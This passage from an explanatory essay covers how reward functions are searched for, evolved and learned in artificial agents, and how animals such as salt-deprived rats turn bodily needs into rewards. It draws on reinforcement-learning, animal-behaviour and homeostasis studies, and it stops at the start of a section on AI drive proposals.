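A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that a correct reward can be a very poor fit for a particular learner. The agent, drawn as a bird, lives in a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

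The bird builds a model of its world from experience and always takes the action that is best according to the model. But the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it can't represent that the worm is never where the bird last ate, and it predicts food where there was food before.

Singh and colleagues searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for *inverse recency*. Inverse recency is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action repeated immediately scores 0, and one the bird last took ten steps ago scores 0.9.

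| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on inverse recency | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the bird typically ate one worm and got stuck. The next worm stays in another corridor until the bird eats it, so a bird that keeps returning to the old spot can go the rest of its life without finding it. Moving at random worked far better. The best reward function made the bird search the corridors systematically. It gave about six times as much reward for an action the bird hadn't tried for ten steps as for eating a worm, yet the bird ate over 370 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating.

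The fitness-based reward matched the designer's objective perfectly, and the bird failed because of its model. A model that recorded where the bird had already looked would also have fixed the problem, but the search couldn't change the model, so it changed the reward.

### A reward that prepares the agent for change

Trying every candidate reward function is feasible when the function is defined by a handful of numbers, but not when it is a neural network. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts a network gradually over many agent lifetimes. The network's input is the agent's entire history, including the task rewards it has received, and its output is the reward for the latest step. The agent learns only from this output and starts each life with a random policy, so only the reward function carries over from one life to the next.

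To improve the network, the method estimates how a small change in its parameters η would have affected the task reward collected over the agent's life:

∇_η J = E[G × ∇_θ log π × ∇_η θ]

The last factor is the effect of the reward's parameters on the policy's parameters θ through the agent's learning. The middle factor is the effect of θ on the probability of the action the agent took, and G is the task reward the agent collected from that action until the end of its life. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace back through, so the method traces back through only a few and uses a separate value function to estimate the rest of G.

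One test placed three objects in a small grid, and the agent went to one of them in each episode. Object A gave a reward of either 1 or −1, C gave the opposite of A, and B always gave −0.5. The rewards for A and C swapped every 250 episodes, so they swapped three times in each 1,000-episode life.

Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than agents trained directly on the task reward or with added exploration bonuses. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for going to the better object. The policy became less certain, and the agent then changed its preference more quickly.

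A simple policy that chooses A with probability p and C otherwise shows why this helps. When the agent chooses A, the size of the resulting adjustment is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.999 the adjustment is a hundred times smaller than at p = 0.9, so a very confident agent learns slowly even when A starts to give −1. It also tries C only once, on average, in its lifetime of a thousand episodes.

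Making the policy less certain before a swap loses little reward. If the agent picks the worse object 10% of the time during the last five episodes before the swap, and loses 2 points each time, it loses about 1 point in total. After the swap, it loses 2 points in every episode in which it still goes to the previously better object. The uncertainty is therefore worthwhile if it shortens the recovery by a single episode.

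But the timing works only because the swaps are regular. The network was trained on many lifetimes with a swap every 250 episodes, and it can use the history to track when the next one is due. If the swaps came at unpredictable times, no episode would be better than another for loosening the policy. A search might then find a reward that keeps the agent slightly uncertain all the time, or one that reacts quickly to the first bad result. An agent trained on the regular schedule and then moved to a world where the swap came at episode 400 would presumably loosen its policy too early, and might be fully committed again when the swap arrived.

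Because C always gives the opposite of A, the network can learn that when one becomes bad, the other becomes good. But nothing in this setup teaches it to prepare the agent for a day when both are bad and B is the best choice.

### Goals that survive a new body

In another test by Zheng and colleagues, A could have a positive or negative value, B's value was never positive, and C's was never negative. The values were fixed within each life but differed between lives. The learned reward discouraged visits to B throughout. It encouraged the agent to try A and C early on, then to keep returning to the better one. In a world with a hidden goal, it likewise encouraged exploration only until the agent had found the goal. The search produced a reward for curiosity because exploring was useful, and the reward stopped encouraging it once it no longer helped.

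This makes the boundary between reward and learned value less sharp than in the boxes experiment. The reward for going to A may be high in one life and low in the next, or even change within a life. The rule stays the same because it takes the agent's history as an input, much as the cleaning robot's reward function took the "quiet" button as an input. The search fixed how to respond to each history. It also fixed the aversion to B, which would be a handicap if B became valuable, because the agent would rarely go there to find out.

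New agents learned well from the old reward function even when their controls changed. Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls for some agents, so that "left" meant right and "up" meant down, and gave others four additional diagonal moves. The network rewards changes in the agent's situation, so it doesn't matter which control produces them. The reward function also worked for Q-learning agents, although the search had used a different learning algorithm.

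Methods that transfer a policy did poorly when the controls were reversed, because the policy specified which buttons to press. With the original controls, though, one of them did better than the learned reward. An agent can use an inherited policy from the first step, but it has to learn from an inherited reward before the reward affects its behavior.

### Inherited goals in an artificial world

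Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population that evolved, as in nature, without an experimenter scoring complete lifetimes. The agents lived, reproduced and died in a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls, and carnivores that hunted them. An agent died if it ran out of energy or health.

Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The *action network* chooses the agent's moves, and learning changes its inherited weights during life. The *evaluation network* outputs a number for how good the current situation is. Its weights are fixed during life, and mutation can change them only from parent to offspring. After every step, the agent compares the new evaluation with the previous one. It becomes more likely to repeat the action if the number has gone up and less likely if it has gone down, so the evaluation network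 supplies the agent's primary reward.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with either alone, but they reported no statistical tests and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population. They stopped each trial after 2,000 steps if any agents were still alive.

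| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Combining evolution and learning again worked best, but adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, while adding learning to evolution gained almost 240. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. Two thousand steps may be too few for useful mutations to spread.

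The agents that relied on learning alone inherited nothing, so their evaluation networks were presumably random, and it isn't clear why learning from random goals should beat not learning at all. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also gained about 200 steps by replacing both neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, a larger gain than evolution had added to learning. So the evidence that inherited goals made the difference is fairly weak, at least over short periods.

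Ackley and Littman followed one successful population well beyond their original time limit, and two things happened to its inherited goals. The first was the *Baldwin effect*, in which behaviour that agents had to learn gradually becomes innate. Early agents had to learn to approach plants, guided by their evaluation networks. An agent that approached plants from birth avoided the time and risk of learning, so selection favoured action networks that did this automatically.

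The second was *shielding*. Once the inherited action network produces good behaviour, a bad evaluation network does less harm, so selection no longer removes it. Suppose a mutation makes an agent evaluate plants as bad. If the agent is born with a strong tendency to eat plants, it may eat enough to reproduce before it learns to avoid them, and its offspring inherit the bad evaluation.

Shielding suggests a hidden danger for a changing world. While conditions stay the same, nobody can tell from behaviour whether the inherited goals are still any good. If the instincts then stop working, agents must fall back on learning, guided by goals that selection may not have maintained for many generations. (The population that Ackley and Littman followed did eventually die out.)

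### Broad goals and specific goals

Environmental change affects some fixed goals more than others. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks had a fairly easy task because their inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined whether it lived and reproduced.

Suppose an evaluation network depends only on the agent's energy. In the version by Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, each move uses 0.3 units of energy and a plant gives up to 100. If an agent were four squares from a plant, its evaluation would fall with each step towards the plant and rise only when it ate. The agent would be slow to learn to approach plants, as were the agents in the boxes experiment that received reward only for eating.

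Another network might also give a positive weight to nearby plants. The input for a plant rises from 0.5 at a distance of four squares to 1 when the plant is adjacent. With a large enough weight, every step toward the plant raises the evaluation, and the agent learns much faster. But if the plants became poisonous, this agent would keep getting rewards for approaching them. The energy-based agent would get no such reward, and if the poison reduced its energy, its evaluation would fall when it ate a plant. It would still have to unlearn its old habits.

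Specific goals thus help an agent learn quickly in the world where they evolved, but broader goals are more likely to remain right when that world changes. Batali and Grundy simulated agents that had to evolve their own evaluations from less obvious inputs. The evolved evaluations were often fairly accurate, but they contained systematic distortions, many of which made good behaviour more likely by exploiting regularities in the agents' worlds. The extra reward for eating while both boxes are open is also such a distortion, and it would no longer be useful if boxes started to close at once.

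Writing one broad reward, such as energy, instead of evolving goals and leaving the rest to evolution can make learning work against evolution. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, tested an energy-based reward with agents that could decide for themselves when to mate. Learning made the agents lose interest in mating because, although reproduction requires energy, an agent rewarded only for energy has no reason to reproduce. Adding a fixed positive reward for mating solved the problem.

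### Rewards that change within a lifetime

If goals change only between generations, an agent born with the wrong ones keeps them for life. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) describes RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), an algorithm that lets agents revise their initial rewards during their lifetimes, through continuous learning and without human intervention.

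Bailey tested RULE in a simplified ecosystem where the population risked dying out unless its behaviour changed. The agents abandoned one behaviour that was initially rewarded but turned out to be harmful, and came to do more of another that was beneficial. They also responded appropriately to new kinds of items that appeared in their environment. In each case, the rewards changed along with the agents' behaviour.

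The harmful behaviour would have been much harder to correct in Ackley and Littman's world, because an agent whose evaluation network favoured it would have kept learning to do it. The population could only have recovered as such agents died and others replaced them. RULE can respond within an agent's lifetime, which is a clear advantage when the environment changes faster than one generation replaces another.

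However, an agent that can change what it finds rewarding could end up rewarding whatever it already does, so something has to determine which changes count as improvements. Batali and Grundy argue that at least one evaluation must be innate. If learning changes an agent's behaviour, some evaluation has to guide that learning. If the agent learned that evaluation too, another evaluation must have guided that learning, and without an innate evaluation the regress would be infinite.

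This argument also applies to RULE, which lets rewards change but fixes the rule for updating them in advance. In an ecosystem, death also removes agents that revise their rewards badly. A single household robot has no such safeguard, so its designer would have to get the updating rule right the first time.

### Who chooses the fitness function

One objection is that this doesn't solve the designer's original problem, because someone who can't write a good reward function for a cleaning robot may be no better at writing a fitness function. If fitness is the number of grams in the bin at the end of each life, and some of the simulated flats contain potted plants, the search will favour reward functions that teach robots to dig soil out of the pots. It may even find a small bonus for approaching flowerpots that no designer would have thought of, and a stronger search makes such results more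 likely.

Bailey wanted to avoid permanent objectives set by the modeller, and criticises both fitness functions and curiosity rewards for relying on them. Even an agent driven only by curiosity follows its designer's decision that exploring comes first, and Bailey notes that such an agent may still need rewards chosen by people to achieve specific goals, such as producing offspring. Ackley and Littman's world also has no written fitness function, but its rules still determine which agents leave descendants. This is fine for studying evolution, but a designer who wants clean floors would have to make reproduction depend on clean floors, which would reintroduce a fitness function.

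Having people judge complete lifetimes would avoid the need for a fitness formula, but it would take far too long. If a search tests 54,000 reward functions in 200 lifetimes each, and a person needs one minute to judge each lifetime, the judging takes 10.8 million minutes, or about 90 years of full-time work. More efficient searches need fewer lifetimes, but most will still have to use an automatic measure of fitness, which is again a proxy for what people want.

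Writing a fitness function instead of a reward function has advantages for the designer. The robot has to calculate its reward from its own sensors, and a scale can't distinguish soil from crumbs. The fitness function is only needed during the search, so in a simulator it can use information the robot will never have, such as the exact amount of dirt on every part of the floor and whether the plant is still in its pot. It can also score the robot at the end of its life, and many objectives are much easier to check then than to reward step by step.

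The designer also doesn't have to predict how a particular learner will respond to a reward. Few people would have guessed that a bird should get six times as much reward for trying something it hasn't done lately as for eating, or that a hungry agent should lose 0.01 points instead of 0.05 when a box is half-open. The search found these numbers by letting agents learn from them. If the fitness function is right, the search avoids many of the errors that designers cause by adding well-meant bonuses.

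Even when the fitness function is right, the reward function can stop serving it after the world changes. Suppose the bird moves to a place where the worm never runs out, so the bird could eat at every step. Under the best reward function from the search, repeating the same meal earns 0.147 points a step, because an action the bird has just taken scores zero for inverse recency. Wandering and returning to each action after ten steps earns about 0.89, so the bird would walk away from unlimited food. Fitness is still the number of worms eaten, and the bird's values may be perfectly accurate, but the reward function is now a bad proxy for fitness.

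A search that included some places with unlimited worms would probably have given more weight to eating. Zheng's method could find a reward that depends on which kind of place the bird seems to be in, based on its history. In both cases, the designer has to include such places in the search before the bird encounters one.

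## Fixed needs and learned values in animals

The simulated bird got 0.147 points for a worm whether it was starving or full. Real animals inherit their primary rewards too, but how much a meal or a drink is worth to them depends on what their bodies lack at the time. Hunger and thirst can change within hours, while the inherited rule that turns them into rewards stays the same for life. Animals also learn where to find things and which signs precede them. When their needs change, they have to apply what they learned in one bodily state to another, sometimes one they have never been in.

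### Rats and a lever that predicted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, created a need for salt in rats that had never experienced one. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so a laboratory rat can live its whole life without running short of salt.

Twelve rats each had a small tube fitted into the mouth, because rats won't usually drink very strong brine by choice. During training, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. Nothing followed a third lever. The squirts arrived whether the rats approached the levers, avoided them or did anything else.

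After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The rats had always found such strong salt disgusting, and without the squirts they could not discover that they would now like it.

| Lever | In the normal state | When first short of salt |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Rats turned away, sometimes pressing against the far wall | Rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it |
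| Sugar | Rats approached and nibbled it | No significant change |
| Control | Almost no approaches | No significant change |

Robinson and Berridge scored slow-motion videos of the rats by counting approaches, sniffs and nibbles and subtracting signs of avoidance. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and grasped and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80% of them also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues near the end of the lever's presentations, as rats do when something tastes good.

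The researchers gave the rats salt again only after this. The rats showed signs of pleasure at the taste 40 times as often as on any previous day, but the lever became no more attractive than it already was. After five days with free access to salt, the rats lost much of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test.

Twelve rats is a small number, but essentially all of them changed in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the control lever did not become more attractive.

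### Why a stored value can't turn positive by itself

Only the rats' bodies had changed, not the levers or what the rats knew about them. If the rats had stored only a value for each lever, like an entry in the cleaning robot's Q-table, they should have kept away from the salt.

Suppose training left the salt lever with a value of −10. Q-learning changes a value only after an experience, so the value is still −10 when the lever first appears in the new state. If no squirt follows, the reward is zero, and with a step size of 0.1 the value rises to −9 and then to −8.1. It gets closer to zero with each presentation but never becomes positive. Under Q-learning, the rats might gradually stop avoiding the lever, but they would have no reason to nibble it.

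Learning separate values for each bodily state wouldn't help either. A rat that had never been short of salt would have no experience of that state, so its values for that state would all still be at their starting level. A starting value high enough to attract the rat to the salt lever would also attract it to the control lever.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have learned what each lever predicted as well as how good or bad it had been. The rats had learned to expect saltiness from the salt lever, and the current state of their bodies determined what saltiness was worth. This effect of bodily state must have been largely inherited, since the rats had never had a chance to learn that salt is good for a salt-deficient rat.

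This needn't involve deliberate planning. Pavlov suggested that a signal comes to activate some of the same brain regions as the thing it predicts. If the lever partly reproduces the brain's response to salt, then whatever makes salt attractive to a deficient rat can make the lever attractive too. (Dayan and Berridge stress that the animal doesn't mistake one for the other. A hungry rat that has learned that another rat's arrival means food will greet and groom the other rat, but won't try to eat it.)

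Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009):

V(now) = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the signal, κ represents the current state of the body and brain, and the last term covers later events. In the state the rat trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If r is −4 and the need for salt raises κ to 400, the first two terms add up to about 2 and the lever becomes attractive. But the same κ would raise the control lever from 0 to about 6, which didn't happen. The formula therefore works only if κ applies only to signals of salt, so the rat still has to know which lever predicts salt.

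The brain measurements also suggest that the need and the signal act together. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. When salt-deficient rats saw the lever, Fos rose by 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Salt-deficient rats that did not see the lever had smaller increases in fewer regions.

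It is less clear which chemical signals matter. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on the animal's need for it. Inactivating the nucleus accumbens weakened the motivation for salt, but blocking dopamine receptors there left salt appetite unchanged.

### When animals act on outdated values

Animals don't always revise their values this quickly. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt didn't perform it more when they first became salt-deficient. They had to taste the salt while deficient before they would work for it. Other experiments did find an immediate increase, at least when the rats had to press a lever closely associated with salt. Robinson and Berridge suspect that the immediate increase depends on a distinctive signal.

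Long training can also make a response persist. An animal that has practised getting a food many times may still work harder when it encounters signals for that food, even after the food has become associated with illness. A signal's effect changes less readily if it predicts the food only indirectly, by predicting another signal.

The usual explanation is that the animal has fallen back on stored values. It can use these immediately, without working out consequences, but they go out of date. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may instead blur the expectation itself. An animal that once expected watermelon may now expect only something juicy and pleasant, so learning that watermelon causes illness doesn't affect the expectation until the animal tastes the fruit again. They offer this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

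In both explanations, the animal lacks a sufficiently detailed prediction when it needs one. The cleaning robot always lacks one, because its Q-table stores a number for the kitchen but not whether the kitchen offers crumbs or potting soil. If the owner changed the reward to exclude soil, the robot would have to learn room by room which of its values were now wrong.

### Reward as a reduction in need

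A theory of what salt is worth to a body with a given amount of sodium needs a rule for turning needs into rewards. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. *Homeostasis* is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, and the ideal level of each quantity is its *set point*. The distance from the set points determines the animal's *drive*, D, and the reward is the fall in drive:

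r = D(H before) − D(H after)

H is the state of the body. Take a single quantity, energy, with a set point of 100, and let the drive be the square of the distance from it. Ten units of food then earn these rewards:

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Energy after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 70 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 105 | 25 | 0 |
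| 100 | 0 | 110 | 100 | −100 |

The reward function is the same in every row, but eating is seven times as rewarding at an energy level of 60 as at 90, and it is punishing at 100. If the units are sodium instead of energy, the last row describes a normal rat given a squirt of brine, and the first row describes the same rat when it is short of sodium.

The function explains why salt became worth having, but not how the rats knew this before tasting any. An ordinary Q-learner with this reward would have learned from the punishment in training and avoided the lever. The rats' behavior could only come from another version that Keramati and Gutkin describe, in which the animal learns to predict what it will receive and then calculates the reward from its current bodily state.

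Squaring the distance also makes the agent averse to risk. At an energy level of 80, a guaranteed ten units earns 300 points, while an even chance of twenty units or none earns 200 on average. Keramati and Gutkin see a biological reason for this, because a rare but severe shortage can kill an animal that would survive many small ones.

### Staying healthy by collecting reward

An agent that collects reward could in principle starve itself to earn reward for recovering. Falling from 60 to 20 loses the agent 4,800 points, and returning to 60 earns them back. If later rewards counted fully, the fall and recovery would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to avoid them.

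Discounting removes this problem. If D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the agent's discounted return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so the agent can increase its return only by reducing the later drives. Maximising reward and staying close to the set point are therefore the same task whenever γ is below 1. At γ = 0.9, the agent loses 4,800 points going to 20 and regains only 4,320 coming back.

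The agent can also learn to prevent a need from arising. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

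The set point for temperature was as appropriate as before, but the learned response was out of date, and it weakened over four sessions without alcohol. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response because warming up early kept them closer to the set point on average. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a formula such as the one with κ can't explain this early response, because the animal's temperature is still normal when the signal arrives, so there is no need yet to act on.

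### Plenty of food and no water

Real bodies have many needs at once. If an animal's reward were simply the sum of its reserves, it could die of thirst beside a growing pile of food and still be collecting reward. Keramati and Gutkin combine the needs in one drive:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of one bodily quantity and hᵢ\* is its set point. The formula uses n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, it reduces to the squared distance used above when there is only one need.

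Suppose food and water both have set points of 100. An animal with 100 of food and 20 of water has the same total as one with 60 of each, but its drive is 6,400, while the other's is about 2,260. The first animal can reduce its drive only by drinking, because its food is already at the set point and any excess would count as a further deviation.

Under this rule, an urgent need also reduces the reward for meeting a minor one. Drinking ten units of water to remove a deficit of ten earns 100 points if the animal has no other deficit, but only about 3 if it also has a food deficit of 40. Eating ten units would earn that animal about 700. If the drive were a sum of squares, drinking would earn 100 with or without the food deficit. Real animals show similar competition between needs. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

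In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) make a related argument about artificial agents. They transform the score on each objective before adding the scores together. In one version, a gain of x counts as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x counts as 1 − eˣ. A loss of 3 on one objective then subtracts 19, and it would take a gain of nearly 200 million on another to make up for it. A gain of 10 adds only 2.4, so the agent refuses to accept a loss of 3 in exchange for a gain of 10, although a simple sum would favour it.

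Smith and colleagues argue that such a rule also limits the damage from a bad proxy, because no single measure can dominate the agent's behaviour. This seems right as long as the other measures reflect the harm. The rule wouldn't protect the potted plant from a robot whose second objective was to keep its battery charged. It also depends on the units of each score, since a loss of 3 grams and a loss of 3 kilograms count the same unless the scores are scaled. Smith and colleagues left the scaling factors at 1 in their experiments.

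### Why sweetness is rewarding and offspring aren't enough

Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, yet animals find sweetness, warmth and salt rewarding in themselves. A reward for offspring alone would match fitness exactly, but the boxes experiment showed one drawback of such a reward, since the agents had nothing to learn from until their first meal. Economists have also asked why people have preferences for things like sweetness and warmth rather than for offspring alone, and their explanation is based on who has which information.

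Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for reproduction, whereas only the individual knows where food is today. Suppose that eating a certain berry raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 55%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a statistician would need to compare roughly 1,600 animals that eat the berry with 1,600 that don't. No animal can learn this from its own life, but selection acts on far more lives than that. However, an animal can learn in an afternoon which bush still has berries, which it could not have inherited as a rule.

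A fixed reward for sweetness combines the two kinds of information. It also arrives within seconds, while the animal can still connect it with what it just did, whereas offspring may take months. An animal that already knew exactly how every food affected its chances of breeding would not need a separate reward for sweetness.

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers why evolution would produce rewards instead of fixed habits. In its model, an individual repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it doesn't know. An inherited habit, such as always going to the northern bushes, fails when the berries grow elsewhere. An individual whose preferences reflect each outcome's contribution to expected offspring can adapt quickly to any pattern of payoffs. Robson shows that the individual can do this with a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about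 probabilities.

The true objective may also be too complicated to calculate. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, notes that limits on computation may lead to simpler preferences than a concern for offspring. A hungry animal, for example, doesn't have time to estimate how each food choice will affect its descendants.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios omit relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. This criticism applies less to the argument about berries, because that argument requires only that animals learn from rewards and that selection can shape those rewards.

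### Evolutionary traps

A reward for sweetness works as long as sweet things are nourishing. Biologists speak of an *evolutionary trap* when the environment changes and animals prefer something useless or harmful because it still has the features that their ancestors did well to follow. In the terms used for machines, the inherited reward has become a bad proxy. (Evolution has no wishes, so fitness takes the place of the designer's objective here.)

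Animals are vulnerable to such traps partly because they judge food and drink by taste, before digestion affects their bodies. In one experiment, thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water quickly began to use a new key when it delivered water to their mouths, but not when it delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs, although this water relieved their thirst just as well. When they stopped drinking depended on the total amount of water they had received by either route.

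Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace the real effect of a meal, K, with an estimate based on its taste, K̂:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by K. If the estimate is right on average, seeking reward keeps the animal healthy. Artificial sweeteners such as saccharin have no calories, but their taste leads animals to expect some, which could explain why animals seek them out.

Salt appetite is a better-measured example. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) models an experiment that gave sodium-deprived rats two bottles for ten minutes. When the choice was between sodium and potassium solutions, potassium made up only about a tenth of what the rats drank. The rats were just as keen on lithium chloride as on sodium, because the nerve fibres that detect sodium also respond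 to lithium. Lithium chloride can't replace the missing sodium, and enough of it makes rats ill.

With the numbers used earlier, a rat with a sodium level of 60 expects ten units from each drink. Successive drinks of real salt earn it 700, 500, 300 and 100 points, after which drinking more becomes unpleasant. Lithium leaves the sodium level at 60, so the rat keeps expecting 700 points from every drink. Its drive function is sound and its need is real, but its inherited estimate of what the taste means is wrong.

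Learning can correct the estimate K̂, which in the model by Duriez and colleagues starts at an innate value and moves towards the effect the rat experiences. With a step size of 0.1, seven drinks of lithium cut the estimate by about half and the expected reward from 700 to about 360. But a rat that can't taste the difference between lithium and real salt will also apply the lower estimate to the salt, which it still needs.

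Rich modern food is a second example. People who binge eat continue when they aren't hungry, and easy access to food loaded with fat, sugar or salt is a prominent risk factor. Keramati and Gutkin represent the appeal of such food with an additional reward, T, that doesn't depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If T is 400, a ten-unit helping of this food earns 300 points at an energy level of 100 and 100 points at 110. Another helping first becomes a punishment at 120, so an animal that considers one helping at a time stops there, 20 units above its set point.

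In the simulations, agents that started in a deprived state and ate ordinary food settled at the set point. Agents whose food had the same calories but a positive T ate more and settled above it. Agents given a choice between the two foods preferred the one with positive T and also settled above the set point.

The extra term makes this result almost inevitable, so evidence for the term has to come from elsewhere. Experiments have found that stimulating certain opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens makes animals eat more, particularly fatty food, and that stimulating the brain's reward circuitry can make them keep eating long after they have met their energy needs. These findings support the idea that some of the reward for food doesn't depend on hunger, but they don't show that this part is a constant added to the reward.

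The two traps need different remedies. A rat can escape its trap by learning to tell lithium from sodium. An animal with a high T may already predict accurately how much it will enjoy the next helping. If so, learning more about the food would not help it, just as practice did not help the robot that dug up the plant. The animal needs a different reward, or surroundings with less of this food.

### Where the set points come from

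Set points are attractive partly because they avoid the circular explanation that animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin define reward by the body's stability, which researchers can measure separately from behaviour. Their theory also makes testable predictions, for example that a large enough portion of food will punish a slightly hungry animal.

But the body may have no stored number that corresponds to a set point. A lake can keep a steady level because inflow balances outflow, and body weight might stay steady in a similar way, an idea known as the *settling point* theory. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can be described by a function that is lowest at the settling point, and that this function serves the same purpose as their drive. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't show what the brain measures.

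Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, raise a different objection, that a drive is more like a minimum requirement to meet than a quantity to maximise, because bodily quantities have lethal limits. They cite mathematical results showing that a single reward cannot represent some goals of this kind.

Suppose an animal gains 10 units of food from a day of foraging, with a 2% risk of death. A day of rest brings no food and no risk. If its average risk must not exceed 1% a day, the animal does best by foraging on half of its days. If the limit is replaced by a penalty of c units for each percentage point of risk, a day of foraging is worth 10 − 2c, so the animal should always forage if c is below 5 and always rest if c is above 5. At exactly 5 it has no preference, so no penalty makes foraging half the time better than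 both always foraging and always resting.

This shows that a limit differs from a penalty, but how much the difference matters for real animals is less certain. A hungry animal has more to gain from foraging than a full one, so an animal that follows a homeostatic reward might forage on some days and rest on others anyway. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a single reward can take account of such changes in state.

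A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the animal will stay within its limits. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and had to learn which direction was bad. On average they converged on the set point, but the largest deviation was 61. If a deviation of 50 had been lethal, at least one agent would have died while learning.

Hamidi and Deacon's main objection is that explaining reward by set points leaves the origin of the set points to be explained. Set points come from evolution, and Keramati and Gutkin also treat them, along with the shape of the drive function, as products of evolution. Batali and Grundy's argument likewise stopped at an innate evaluation. Hamidi and Deacon go further and point out that evolution requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it can't explain where the first such organisms came from.

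Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in thermodynamics. In their preferred account, life could have begun with two chemical processes that would each stop on their own but that keep each other going. One produces catalysts and the other encloses them in a container. Together they form a unit that can succeed or fail at persisting, which Hamidi and Deacon consider the simplest way of having a goal. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how to get from there to a brain, or to a satisfactory theory of human agency.

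Their regress seems real, but it barely weakens the homeostatic theory. Low sodium explains why the rats went to the lever, even if no one can explain how sodium came to matter to living things. The origin of the set points matters more when an engineer chooses them. Hamidi and Deacon argue that an artificial agent whose designer supplies its reward function has only borrowed goals. Like Bailey, they don't think adding curiosity changes this.

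## Proposals to give AI systems fixed drives and learned values

An animal inherits a few rewards and learns to value almost everything else, and several AI researchers want to build machines that work similarly. They disagree about which part a designer should set in advance. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, would let users keep adjusting the reward. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, wants designers to find out how human social instincts work and write something similar into the reward function. Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner have an agent learn its reward from a caregiver during a kind of childhood.

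### Rewards built from measurements

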